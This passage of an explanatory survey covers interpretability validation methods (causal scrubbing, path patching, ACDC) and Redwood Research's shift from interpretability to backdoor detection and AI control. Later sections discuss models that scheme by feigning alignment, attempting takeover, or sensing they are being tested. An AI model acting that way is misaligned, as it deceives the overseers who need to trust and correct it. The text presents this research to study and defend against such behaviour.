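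A network like this suits causal scrubbing because it does only one task, does it almost perfectly, and has few enough possible inputs that a researcher can list them all. The explanation of how it works is also an exact algorithm, whereas a language model seems to combine many approximate rules.

Chan also mentioned Marius Hobbhahn and Stefan Heimersheim, who used similar tests to confirm their solutions to two challenges set by Stephen Casper. Casper had trained small networks on secret labelling rules and invited readers to work out the rules.

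| Who | What they tested | How they used the method | Connection to Redwood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | Parenthesis checker; two-layer language model | Full procedure on the first; mostly resampling along paths on the second | Invented the method |
| Variengien | IOI circuit in GPT-2 small | Resampling along paths | Worked there at the time |
| *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* | Short hand-written programs | Full procedure | Redwood supplied software, teaching material and computing power |
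| Chan | Modular arithmetic and group composition | His own implementation | Co-author of the method |
| Hobbhahn and Heimersheim | Casper's two challenges | "CaSc-style tests", in Chan's words | Not on the Redwood team |
| A reader of the original post | One example | An implementation written over a weekend | None known |

The largest model in the table is GPT-2 small, and the person who tested it worked at Redwood. There were surely other runs, because Redwood taught the method at a bootcamp, where participants must have practised it. But in the three years of circuit research published after 2022, there is no well-known case of anyone outside Redwood running the full procedure on an ordinary language model and reporting the score.

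### What a citation can show

Given this record, causal scrubbing has a surprisingly good reputation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, describes causal scrubbing and interchange interventions as the "two popular approaches" to checking whether a circuit causes a behaviour.

Papers cite the method for very different reasons. Heimersheim and Nanda's guide to activation patching lists it among its references. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains it in an appendix on terminology, to help readers connect Redwood's terms to its own. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) restates it in the Stanford group's formal language and explains why it does not fit the paper's general account of circuit analysis. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) builds on it to make a different tool, which searches for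 circuits and considers a much smaller class of hypotheses.

A citation count would treat all four as equal, though none of them required a researcher to apply causal scrubbing to a model. A high count is good evidence that researchers know of the idea and feel they should relate their own work to it, but it is poor evidence that they used it. Citation counts can also miss real use. Chan's test of modular arithmetic, for instance, appears as one sentence in a forum comment, which no citation database is likely to record.

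A full run of causal scrubbing differs from looser versions in how it treats the components inside the circuit. Most circuit tests ablate everything outside the circuit and leave the inside alone. Causal scrubbing also replaces the activations that are important under the hypothesis with activations from other inputs that have the same value of the named feature. *Causal Abstraction* says that "every single connection in the network is being intervened upon." A paper that names no feature has no way to choose matching inputs, so it has not tested what its components represent, even if it resamples activations and cites Chan and colleagues. By this standard, Redwood's own induction experiments and Variengien's test of the IOI circuit were only partial uses.

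### Implementation, cost and teaching

Redwood's pseudocode for the algorithm is only about forty lines long, but most of the work is in implementing it. A researcher has to rewrite the model as a graph whose nodes match the hypothesis, run different inputs along different paths, and write code that finds other inputs with the same value of each feature. Neel Nanda, who was writing a glossary of the field at the time, called the exact algorithm "pretty involved and convoluted" and referred confused readers to Redwood's "100 page doc".

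Tao Lin's software for the project was not public when the posts came out. When a reader asked for it, one reply was that Redwood would hopefully release something within a few weeks. Another was that people should write their own version, because Redwood's was probably "more of a pain than it's worth" for anyone without a particular reason to use it. Redwood later published the code, along with exercises from REMIX, its bootcamp on mechanistic interpretability.

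This supports Shlegeris's word "moderately". The missing software may have put people off in the first weeks, when interest was probably highest. But a reader produced a limited version in a weekend, Chan wrote one by hand, and *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* managed well with Redwood's help. Researchers in this field routinely write more complicated code when they think it will be worth the effort.

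The computation required is a more serious obstacle, but only for some hypotheses. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, co-written by causal scrubbing co-author Adrià Garriga-Alonso, calls the method "impractical for somewhat complicated causal hypotheses" because of the exponential number of paths. Small hypotheses need very little computation. The most complicated one for the parenthesis checker mixed up to 51 strings per run, so 2,000 runs needed at most about 100,000 passes through a three-layer model. The computation required can explain why nobody scrubbed a detailed account of a large model, but not why so few people scrubbed a circuit with a handful of nodes.

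Publishing the method as forum posts may also have limited its use. The IOI paper appeared in 2023 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, after peer reviewers had required changes to qualify several of its claims. Causal scrubbing was not peer reviewed before it came out, and readers learned from the comments that a constant guess would have beaten the final parenthesis hypothesis. Academics who wanted to test claims about features could also use interchange interventions, an established alternative. The forum format did not keep people from hearing about the method, however, as the citations show.

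### Low scores and a high bar

The claim that researchers avoided the method because it made their work look bad is hard to test, since few people would admit to it. If it is true, the runs published by outsiders should mostly involve explanations that pass. Chan's examples fit this pattern, but they also involve small networks, where the method takes little compute and explanations are easier to get right, so the pattern could be due to convenience rather than fear of embarrassment.

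In one documented case, the researchers had plenty of computing power and skill. OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) drew heavily on causal scrubbing, but the researchers found even half of the test much harder to pass than mean ablation, and validated their circuits with mean ablation. They were open about this and hoped later work would meet the full standard. So a low score can lead researchers to choose an easier test even when they aren't hiding anything.

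Some researchers thought the test itself was at fault. Nanda welcomed the method when it came out, especially the idea that an explanation is a claim about which inputs are interchangeable. But he worried that it "sets the bar too high for something being a legit circuit". A real mechanism might fail the test because the swaps disrupt other things.

He expanded on the argument a year later, in the December 2023 dialogue by ryan_greenblatt and colleagues. Any ablation, he said, takes the model somewhat outside its normal operation. Resampling can bring in odd information from the other input. Components may also have a secondary role of partly cancelling or reinforcing each other, so replacing one can do damage that has little to do with its main function. Some of the lost performance would then reflect "clumsiness in our ablations" rather than a different algorithm the researcher had missed.

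Shlegeris disagreed. He asked why anyone should assume that the ablation caused the error, when the simpler possibility was that the explanation was wrong in an important way. If the model relies on two heads cancelling each other out, that is part of how the model works, and an explanation that leaves it out is incomplete.

Both have a point, because they are asking different questions. Shlegeris's reply works if the question is whether the explanation accounts for the model's performance. But a researcher may only want to know whether a mechanism exists and contributes something, and a head can be a real name mover even if other heads depend on its output in ways nobody has described. Most circuit papers, when read carefully, make this weaker kind of claim. A low scrubbing score for such a paper is accurate but doesn't refute its main finding, which may be another reason researchers felt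 little pressure to report one.

This also complicates Shlegeris's claim that the field didn't care about validation. Researchers went on testing circuits after 2022, and some studied the tests themselves. But they mostly checked whether a set of components was sufficient for a behaviour, and much less often whether each component did what the paper said it did. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* calls finding which paths matter for a task "the now standard circuit discovery problem", and causal scrubbing was designed for a harder problem than that.

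### How Redwood left interpretability

Another reason few researchers adopted the method is that the people best placed to improve it stopped working on it. Neither Shlegeris nor Chan lists this reason. In his review, Shlegeris said that causal scrubbing was important in convincing Redwood to leave interpretability, and that he was glad of it. He and Greenblatt gave a much longer account, with several causes, in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, published in January 2026.

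One reason few researchers used causal scrubbing was the scores it gave. The team applied the method to explanations it had thought were good, and Shlegeris said the results "kind of shook us a little".

Another was research by Ryan Greenblatt, most of which Redwood never published. Greenblatt tried to explain how language models with two to four layers decide whether the next word is "is" or "was". He chose this question because it accounts for a relatively large part of a model's loss, whereas he thought other researchers tended to choose behaviours that were easy to explain. He rewrote the models as sums of terms, with first-order terms for the effect of each earlier word by itself, second-order terms for the effects of pairs, and so on. He then read a great deal of web text to see what each term was doing.

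He found a mass of small rules. For example, the model might pay more attention to a word if it was capitalised, and another term would then subtract part of the effect. He saw no obvious way to reproduce the model's predictions except by training another machine learning model. He concluded more generally that researchers often find one real mechanism and present it as the explanation, without checking how much of the effect it accounts for. There may be a long tail of other mechanisms, and the one they found may not be the most important. He warned that the results came from small models and might not fully apply to large ones, though he suspected that larger models mostly don't improve the situation.

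Redwood published causal scrubbing in December 2022, while it was running REMIX. During a week's break, Shlegeris wondered whether mechanistic interpretability made sense at all. The team then listed the possible uses of a model's internals and found that, for most of them, the natural first project did not involve explanations that people could understand.

In 2023 the team tried some of these uses. In one project, it tried to detect backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) while a model is running. The team began with complicated methods, some based on ideas from causal scrubbing, and eventually found that simple baselines did better. Later that year it moved to AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm. Both men now think they should not have worked on interpretability in those years.

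Low scores were therefore only part of the reason the team left interpretability, and the review's summary that the negative results "led to us abandoning work on interpretability" is too simple. When the team left, several ideas for the method were unfinished, including an adversary that chooses the swaps, a probabilistic version, and an automated search for hypotheses. Researchers who came to causal scrubbing in mid-2023 found a demanding test with no agreed passing score, developed by a team that no longer believed in the project the test was meant to serve.

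### Faithful explanations or useful ones

By the time of his review, Shlegeris no longer thought measures of faithfulness mattered much. He believed nobody had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy model, and he didn't expect anyone to. Another commenter took him to mean explanations that people can fully understand. That reading leaves open whether an unlabelled circuit could be useful. Shlegeris recommended that people working with a model's internals judge a technique by how well it performs on some other task, such as detecting when a model has tampered with the measurements people use to check its work.

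The dialogue by ryan_greenblatt and colleagues shows why Greenblatt and a co-author thought partial explanations were of so little use. They argue that even weak language models achieve most of the possible improvement in predicting text. Suppose a model that knows only how common each word is has a loss of 7 nats per token, while GPT-3.5 has a loss of 1.9 and GPT-4 has 1.8. (These figures are invented, but Greenblatt's rough estimate gives a similar result.) An explanation of GPT-4 that brings the loss down to 1.9 has recovered 5.1 of the 5.2 nats, or 98%. Yet the explained part of GPT-4 predicts text no better than GPT-3.5, and may leave out whatever makes GPT-4 more dangerous. This is why they wanted explanations to recover about 99% of the loss.

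Nanda called this a compelling point, but he doubted that GPT-4 is slightly better everywhere. He thought GPT-4 more likely gets a few crucial things right that GPT-3.5 gets wrong. In the invented example, the difference of 0.1 nats could come from one token in fifty on which GPT-4 does better by 5 nats. A researcher could then test an explanation on those tokens alone, where GPT-3.5 would do badly and a score well below 99% would still be informative. Arthur Conmy made a similar argument in the comments. Greenblatt agreed that it would be impressive to explain 80% of GPT-4's performance on a task where GPT-3.5 does half as well. But he expected this to be much harder than recovering 80% of the loss on web text, because success at a task like programming depends on getting many things right at once.

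Nanda's best example of a thorough explanation was the account of a "copy suppression" head in GPT-2 small, which makes the model less likely to repeat a word that has already appeared. Callum McDougall, Conmy and Cody Rushing had tested this account on ordinary text and recovered 77% of the head's effect, or 30–40% with a more specific version. Shlegeris replied that he would not call 30–40% a complete explanation, and that the required standard might be "many nines of reliability". They disagreed even more sharply about induction heads. Shlegeris guessed that "they do induction" might be less than 1% of an explanation by his preferred measure. Nanda found this "crazy low" and expected a simple program that does strict induction to recover perhaps 10–20% of such a head's effect on the loss. Greenblatt thought Nanda's estimate was about right, given the causal scrubbing results.

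They agreed more about what would change their minds. Shlegeris suggested that Nanda's students take a task on which a large model is much better than a small one, work out an explanation from the large model, and use it to bring the small model 80% of the way to the large one's performance. He expected them to fail. Nanda wanted his students to work out why a chatbot refuses some requests, and Greenblatt proposed counting their explanation as a success if it helped them find innocent-looking prompts that the chatbot would also refuse. Greenblatt added that researchers should compare any such result with what they could have learned just by experimenting with the chatbot.

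It is hard to judge explanations by their usefulness in detecting scheming, in which a model pretends to be aligned while pursuing other goals. Researchers have no confirmed natural case to test on, so they would have to build one. Shlegeris pointed out that a model built using only simple training methods may be much easier to catch than a real schemer, while builders free to use any method could design a model to defeat the tools, which a real schemer might not manage. Success on such a test would therefore be weak evidence about real schemers, the case that matters most. This is an argument for measuring faithfulness directly. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* likewise treats a way of validating explanations as necessary for any safety guarantee based on them.

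Greenblatt doubted that faithfulness would be enough either. Even if researchers could replace a model with a huge program in which every variable made sense, he thought scheming might still arise from unforeseen interactions between its parts. He did not expect evidence from mechanistic interpretability to make him more than ten times as confident that a model was not scheming. He was more hopeful about showing that a model was scheming, because a single prompt that led it to attempt a takeover would be strong evidence of deception, and researchers could find one without a complete explanation.

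The dialogue ended without agreement, but Nanda later moved a long way towards judging methods by their usefulness. In 2025 Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, summarised him as believing that the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead". At the end of that year, his team announced in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering. It would work on problems that directly affect the safety of advanced AI and measure progress on proxy tasks, which resemble the real goal and can be tested today. The team also recommended starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting a model or reading its written reasoning, and designing new ones only after these fail. In a talk on the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cited Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model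 can tell that it is being tested, where adding a vector to the model's activations had worked better than more complex techniques.

About two years after the dialogue, a commenter objected that easily measured tasks can mislead a whole field. The commenter argued that researchers might learn to adjust a model's behaviour and produce attractive pictures of its workings without noticing how much else was going on inside it. Nanda replied that people learn which research ideas work by seeing whether they can do anything new with them.

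Shlegeris has moved slightly in the other direction. In the podcast, he and Greenblatt remained pessimistic about understanding whole models, but Shlegeris said he now thinks interpretability research can be good for other reasons. He wished Redwood had worked like biologists with the first microscope, who looked at whatever seemed interesting, measured it in a straightforward way and reported what they saw.

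## What path patching and resampling ablation took from it

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching in November 2022 to trace the IOI circuit. Redwood Research published causal scrubbing a month later and named the IOI project as a strong inspiration. In April 2023, another Redwood team used parts of causal scrubbing to turn path patching into a general test. Other researchers adopted path patching, and the practice of replacing activations with ones from another input, much more readily than the full causal scrubbing procedure.

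### Patching one connection

Suppose a network has three components that each output one number. A copies the input, B doubles A's output, and C adds the outputs of A and B to give the answer. For an input of 1, the answer is 1 + 2 = 3, and for an input of 3, it is 3 + 6 = 9.

A affects C directly and also through B. Activation patching can't separate these two routes. If a researcher runs the network on 1 but sets A's output to 3, B changes too, and the answer becomes 9. Wang and colleagues' method isolates the direct route from A (the sender) to C (the receiver) with four runs:

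1. Run the network on the other input, 3, and save A's output, which is 3.
2. Run it on the original input, 1, and save every output.
3. Run it on 1 again with A set to 3 and B frozen at its original value of 2. C now computes 3 + 2 = 5. Save this value.
4. Run it on 1 once more with only C set to the saved value, and let everything after C respond.

The answer rises from 3 to 5, so the direct route produces 2 of the total change of 6. The fourth run gives no new information here because C is the end of the network. In the IOI work, the receiver was often the query, key or value input of a later head, and the fourth run showed how changing that input affected the model's answer.

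The team ran the method on more than 200 pairs of sentences, each made up of an original IOI sentence and another with the same template but three unrelated names. They froze the other attention heads and let the MLP layers recompute, so a "direct" path between two heads could pass through any MLP layers between them. Starting from the output, they patched each head's direct path to the logits. Patching three of the heads caused a large drop in the logit difference, and patching two others caused a large increase. The team called the first group name movers and the second negative name movers. They then patched the paths from earlier heads to the name movers' queries, found the four S-inhibition heads, and kept working backwards in the same way.

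### Patching any set of paths

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any number of complete paths from input to output. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill had also co-written causal scrubbing, and the new version uses its treeified model. In the example there are two paths, so the treeified network has two copies of the input:

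$$G_T(x_0, x_1) = x_0 + 2x_1$$

Here $x_0$ feeds the direct route and $x_1$ feeds the route through B. The researcher lists the paths that supposedly matter, then gives those paths a reference input $x_r$ and all the others a second input $x_c$.

A hypothesis consists of the graph, the set of important paths, a distribution of input pairs, and a measure $\delta$ of how far apart two outputs are. Its score starts from the average unexplained effect,

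$$\text{AUE} = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta\big(G(x_r),\, G_H(x_r, x_c)\big)\big]$$

where $G_H$ is the network with its unimportant paths patched. Dividing by the AUE of the hypothesis that no path matters, and subtracting the result from 1, gives the proportion explained. With $x_r = 1$ and $x_c = 3$, the four possible hypotheses score as follows.

| Paths that supposedly matter | Output | Unexplained effect | Proportion explained |
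|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 + 2 = 3 | 0 | 100% |
| Only the route through B | 3 + 2 = 5 | 2 | 67% |
| Only the direct route | 1 + 6 = 7 | 4 | 33% |
| Neither | 3 + 6 = 9 | 6 | 0% |

In the IOI experiments, the team swapped the connection they were studying and looked for a drop in performance. Here, as in causal scrubbing, the researcher swaps everything else and expects performance to stay the same.

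Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call path patching a simpler special case of causal scrubbing that makes no claim about which inputs are equivalent at a node. In effect, it treats every important node as storing the entire input, so the only permitted replacement is the input itself. Each run needs two inputs, whereas causal scrubbing needed up to 51 for the final parenthesis hypothesis. Path patching therefore takes little enough compute to use on larger models, and the team applied it to GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as GPT-2 small. It also disrupts the model slightly less than causal scrubbing, because all the unimportant paths share one input and keep their usual correlations with one another.

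The drawback is that a hypothesis can no longer specify what a component represents. In the earlier model that checks whether either of two digits is greater than 3, the claim that only the first digit matters scores 29% under both methods. But causal scrubbing gave 100% to the hypothesis with the right thresholds and 60% to the one with a threshold of 5 for the first digit. In path patching, both become the hypothesis that the paths through both nodes matter, which scores 100%.

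Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues fixed one of causal scrubbing's faults. Their average unexplained effect (AUE) measures the difference on each input before averaging, so gains on some inputs can't hide losses on others, as they did in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*. They also warned that even a poor hypothesis can score near 100% when the model is confident, because patching every path then produces a very large loss. They suggested using a uniform guess or the class frequencies as the baseline instead, which would have exposed the problem with the parenthesis checker.

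An explanation can also get a perfect score while leaving out components the model uses. For example, if a model uses five identical components but any three are enough to produce its answer, an explanation that includes only three will score perfectly. Causal scrubbing would accept this incomplete explanation too. Wang and colleagues' completeness test would catch it, because removing those three components leaves two in the full model and none in the explanation.

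### Induction heads again

The team then repeated the induction experiment on a two-layer model with the same three heads in the same roles. This time they used all of the first 300 tokens of 100,000 web texts, instead of selecting places where induction tends to help. A score of 0% meant that the model did no better than it would if the two induction heads were run on another text.

| Hypothesis | Proportion explained |
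|---|---|
| Textbook account | 28.2% |
| Add first-layer heads that read the token at their own position | 48.6% |
| Let queries and keys use three consecutive tokens | 55.2% |
| Let head 1.5 also see the token it might copy | 73.5% |

The first two refinements resemble those in the causal scrubbing experiments, where the corresponding scores were 35%, 62% and 76%. The new scores are lower, but both the data and the metric had changed, so it is unclear from this comparison which change lowered them.

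The choice of metric matters for an article that mentions the Newport Folk Festival and then the Newport Jazz Festival. At the second "Newport", the original model wrongly predicts "Folk" by induction. The patched model is worse at induction, so it has a lower loss on "Jazz". A comparison of average losses would count this in the explanation's favour. The AUE counts it as an error because the explanation failed to reproduce the original model's behaviour.

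Such cases led the team to propose that head 1.5 also does what they called parroting, treating any earlier token as likely to appear again regardless of the token before it. The third hypothesis left 24% of the baseline effect unexplained on tokens where induction helps, but 54% on tokens where copying anything from earlier in the text helps. When the team added the paths that parroting would need, the score rose to 73.5%. The rise is weak evidence for parroting in particular, since the new paths could carry any information about those tokens. Better evidence comes from the gap between the two sets of tokens and from attention patterns that favoured certain tokens in any context.

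### A random text or a matched prompt

Path patching works with any second input, and a researcher has to choose one. It can be a random draw from the dataset or a matched counterfactual, a copy of the original prompt with one thing changed. For the IOI sentence about Mary and John, the options include these:

| Source of the replacement | What it still shares with the original |
|---|---|
| A random web page | Hardly anything |
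| A random IOI sentence | One name occurs twice, and a name comes next |
| The same template with three unrelated names | The wording, and that a name comes next |
| The same sentence with the first two names swapped | Both names, and which of them occurs twice |

Swapping in activations from another input can't reveal a component that carries only information the two inputs share. If the other input is a random IOI sentence, for example, a head that signals only that some name is repeated would look useless. A random web page shares almost nothing with the original input, so using one may also pick out components that merely recognise English prose.

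Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues showed how noise and resampling differ, using prompts of the form "The organization estimates that 40-" with numbers from 0 to 100. GPT-2 small continues such prompts with a number 88.1% of the time. The team disrupted one head at a time, either by adding random noise to the number in the prompt, as in causal tracing, or by substituting another number. For head 5.6, noise reduced the chance of a numerical answer to 82.5%, while another number left it at 88.0%. For head 6.1, the figures were 83.9% and 88.3%. Both heads probably help the model recognise that the prompt contains a number, which it still does after the substitution. When the team disrupted all the heads together, noise reduced the chance to 26.9%, while another number left it at 88.1%, although the model's predictions of which number came next changed greatly.

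The matched prompts isolated the heads that use the number's value. Two heads, 9.1 and 8.8, explained 72.8% of the effect, and eight of the model's 144 heads explained 98.0%. These scores provide little information about how the model produces a number at all.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes to the prompt when exploring, because these show what each component tracks. To confirm a circuit, they recommend using prompts that vary everything the circuit supposedly handles, replacing all the activations outside the circuit, and checking that the behaviour persists.

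Matched prompts can also test what a component represents. Wang and colleagues tested whether the S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from John by passing on the name itself or its position in the sentence. They replaced these heads' outputs with those from altered sentences and measured the logit difference, which was normally 3.55. It fell to 2.45 when the altered sentence had other names in the same positions, and to −0.99 when it had the same repeated name but in the other position. The heads pass on both kinds of information, but position matters more.

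Wang's team then tested whether the position signal came from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Replacing those heads' outputs with their outputs on sentences with altered positions caused at least 88% of the drop caused by patching the S-inhibition heads. Using outputs from sentences with different names in the same positions caused less than 8%. The second experiment works like a swap in causal scrubbing. If the heads carry only the position, their activations should be interchangeable between any two sentences where the position is the same. Wang's team designed this swap by hand for one group of heads, whereas causal scrubbing requires such swaps for every node in an explanation.

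### Several names for the same operation

The vocabulary makes these connections hard to follow. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* includes a guide that translates Redwood's terms into three levels of ablation. A node ablation replaces a component's output for everything that receives it. An edge ablation replaces it for only one of those recipients, and a branch ablation replaces the input to a complete path in the treeified model.

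| Redwood's name | Later description |
|---|---|
| Knockout, used to test the IOI circuit | Mean ablation of the nodes outside the circuit |
| Path patching, as in the IOI paper | Resampling ablation of single edges |
| Path patching, as in Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | Resampling ablation of the branches outside the circuit |
| Causal scrubbing | Resampling ablation of branches both inside and outside the circuit |

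So "path patching" has two meanings. Many later papers use the term in the first sense, which doesn't require a treeified model and avoids the exponential number of paths.

Heimersheim and Nanda treat activation patching, interchange intervention and resampling ablation as names for one technique. They advise against "causal tracing", because some people use it for patching in general and others only for the version with noise. *Causal Abstraction* also proposes treating "activation patch" and "interchange intervention" as synonyms. It describes the IOI version of path patching as a recursive interchange intervention, in which the inserted value comes from a run that already contained an intervention. In the example with three components, that value is the 5 that the third run produces and the fourth run uses.

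These synonyms describe what happens to the activations but not what the researcher predicts. Researchers often predict a particular change in the answer when they run an interchange intervention and no change when they run a resampling ablation.

### Earlier work and independent invention

The practice of inserting activations from another input predates Redwood's work. Causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics, already had methods for separating a direct effect from one that passes through an intermediate variable. In 2020 Jesse Vig and colleagues applied it to language models. They changed "nurse" to "man" in "The nurse said that", which changes the model's continuation from "she" to "he", and measured how much of the effect passed through particular neurons and attention heads. Wang and colleagues present path patching as a generalisation of that work. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues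 show that their patched output exactly equals a deterministic version of the path-specific effect, a quantity Judea Pearl had defined for causal models in general. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) proposed mediation analysis as a common foundation for the field, because most studies shared neither theory nor methods of evaluation.

Interchange interventions also predate causal scrubbing. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* traces them to a 2020 study of how transformers judge whether one sentence follows from another. By 2021 researchers outside the Stanford group had used the method to look for representations of meaning in language models. The related-work discussion in Redwood's post covered ablation, causal tracing and ARC's heuristic arguments, but a reader brought up the Stanford research in the comments. One person replied that it was "a pretty different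 algorithm" for a related problem. Another commenter argued that the two methods were different implementations of one idea, but partly retracted this after co-writing the comparison by Jenner and colleagues, having underestimated the effect of treeification. Redwood seems to have developed its similar method independently.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues explicitly credited causal scrubbing, and a developer of automated circuit discovery said it had inspired their method too. Causal scrubbing extended the earlier work with a rule for deriving every swap from a written hypothesis and making all the swaps at once.

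### Resampling in later practice

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* also compares the methods of seven studies. Only the IOI paper tested its circuit with mean ablation. The other six inserted activations from another run of the model. Two of them, from 2020 and 2022, predate causal scrubbing, and they ran the model on an altered input and restored the original activations in the components under study. Three of the four later studies ran the model on the original input and replaced activations outside the circuit with those from an altered prompt. They combined the IOI paper's way of testing a circuit with the kind of replacement that causal scrubbing recommends.

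Direct influence is plausible because people involved in causal scrubbing also co-wrote the three studies. Alexandre Variengien co-wrote the one on how GPT-2 compares numbers, and Adrià Garriga-Alonso co-wrote the one on automated circuit discovery. Neel Nanda, who had given feedback on causal scrubbing before it was published, co-wrote the one on how a model recalls which sport an athlete plays. But seven selected studies can't show how common the practice was across the field.

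In their guide, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend altered prompts over zero and mean ablation, mainly because altered prompts let researchers change one feature while holding the others fixed. This differs from Redwood's main reason. Heimersheim and Nanda treat keeping the model closer to its normal operation as a secondary advantage, for which they cite both causal scrubbing and a 2021 paper.

They also explain what this kind of replacement can miss. If either of two components is enough to produce the answer, replacing one at a time has no effect, so both look unimportant. Restoring one original activation at a time in a run on the altered prompt finds both. But if the model needs both components, restoring only one does nothing, while replacing either one breaks the behaviour. Causal scrubbing replaces all the parts that a hypothesis leaves out in the same run, so it would detect that the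 hypothesis is missing a pair of backups, which one-at-a-time patching overlooks.

By 2025 these techniques were well established. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, describes path patching as a way to study how components affect one another, and credits Wang's team with an early use of it and Goldowsky-Dill's team with generalizing it. Researchers still accepted other ways of replacing activations besides resampling. OpenAI validated its sparse circuits with mean ablation in 2025, and *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* used both zero ablation and resampling in 2026.

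## Automated circuit discovery

Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit by patching one connection at a time and working backwards from the output. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 connections between its attention heads and MLP layers, so anyone doing this by hand has to guess where to look. In April 2023 Arthur Conmy, who had co-written the IOI paper, and four colleagues published ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), an algorithm that tests every connection.

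*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* splits circuit research into three steps. Researchers first choose a behaviour, with prompts that produce it and a way to measure it. They then decide how finely to divide the model into components. Finally, they patch repeatedly until they have removed as many components and connections as they can. ACDC automates only the third step.

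### Deleting one edge at a time

ACDC needs a set of ordinary prompts and a matching set of corrupted prompts that don't produce the behaviour. For the IOI task, the corrupted prompts contain three unrelated names.

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and save every activation.
2. Run it on the ordinary prompts, starting with the full graph and with the output node.
3. Choose one edge into that node and replace what flows along it with the saved activation.
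4. Compare the resulting next-token probabilities with the original model's. If the replacement widens the gap between them by less than a threshold $\tau$, delete the edge permanently. Otherwise restore it.
5. Do the same for every other edge into the node, then move back to the next node and continue until the inputs.

The gap is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the full model $G$ and the remaining graph $H$, averaged over the prompts:

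$$D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) = \sum_y p_G(y) \ln \frac{p_G(y)}{p_H(y)}$$

It is zero when the two give every token $y$ the same probability. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 90% and "John" 10%, three heads feed the output, and $\tau$ is 0.0575, the value the team used for its main IOI result.

| Edge tested | Probability of "Mary" without it | KL divergence | Increase | Decision |
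|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 to output | 88% | 0.002 | 0.002 | Delete |
| Head 2 to output | 60% | 0.226 | 0.224 | Keep |
| Head 3 to output | 85% | 0.011 | 0.009 | Delete |

For head 1, the divergence is $0.9 \ln(0.9/0.88) + 0.1 \ln(0.1/0.12) = 0.002$. The deletion of head 1's edge is permanent, so the tests of heads 2 and 3 start from 0.002 instead of zero. ACDC next tests the edges into head 2. If head 1 has no other route to the output, deleting the edges into head 1 doesn't change the output, so ACDC deletes them too.

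The threshold limits how much each deletion can add to the divergence, but not the total. Twenty deletions that each added 0.05 would all pass and together add 1.0. For comparison, if a model is certain of the right name, replacing its prediction with a coin flip between the two names gives a divergence of only 0.69. The result can also depend on the order of the tests. On the induction task, the team got better circuits when it tested the heads within a layer in increasing numerical order.

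### Recovering circuits that people had already found

ACDC's best-known result is on the greater-than circuit, which GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. Researchers had earlier traced this circuit by hand. ACDC kept 68 edges, which covered all five types of component they had described. All 68 were among the 262 edges in the ACDC team's version of the manual circuit, so ACDC found about a quarter of that circuit's edges.

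On the IOI task, ACDC took eight minutes on one graphics processor and kept nine attention heads, all among the 26 in the published circuit. It also recovered most of a circuit that completes Python documentation in a four-layer model. The recovered part included a head that the original researchers had added only late in their work, and showed where that head belonged in the circuit.

The documentation task also shows why recovering a known circuit may prove little, since the known circuit may not reproduce the model's behaviour. ACDC closely recovered the manual circuit, finding 34 edges where the manual one had 37. The full model favoured the right variable name by 0.48 logits on average, but when the team ran each circuit alone, ACDC's favoured a wrong name by 1.7 and the manual one by 1.6. A larger ACDC circuit, with 258 edges, favoured the right name by 0.58.

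To compare settings, the team ran ACDC at many thresholds and calculated the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is roughly the chance that a method ranks an edge from the known circuit above an edge outside it. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one 0.5. The last two rows of the table cover models built by Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into transformers, so their correct circuits are known for certain.

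| Task | Corrupted prompts, KL divergence | Corrupted prompts, task's own metric | Zero ablation, task's own metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python documentation | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Greater-than | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| IOI | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Tracr: proportion of x's | not used | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Tracr: reversing a list | not used | 0.20 | 1.00 |

With corrupted prompts and KL divergence, ACDC beat two methods adapted from network pruning on all three language tasks. But no setting worked everywhere, and someone looking for an unknown circuit can't check which setting is right. Even the 68-edge greater-than circuit came from a run with the task's own metric, which did worse than a random ranking across all thresholds. (The team drew its curves pessimistically between thresholds, which lowers the scores somewhat.)

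ACDC also tends to miss components that work against the right answer. When it used logit difference as the metric, it never found the IOI circuit's negative name mover heads, because removing them improves the score. With KL divergence, it found them only at a very low threshold, and the resulting 443-edge graph also included several heads that the IOI paper had not mentioned. ACDC may have included those heads by mistake, or Wang and colleagues may have missed them.

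ACDC can also miss components that back each other up. Suppose two heads output $x = 1$ and $y = 1$, and an MLP layer computes $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x - y)$, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. This is an OR gate, because the result is 1 if either input is 1. Setting $x$ to zero leaves the result at 1, so ACDC deletes the edge from the first head to the MLP. Setting $y$ to zero as well would change the result to 0, so ACDC keeps the second edge and reports a circuit with only one of the two heads.

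### Proposing a circuit and testing an explanation

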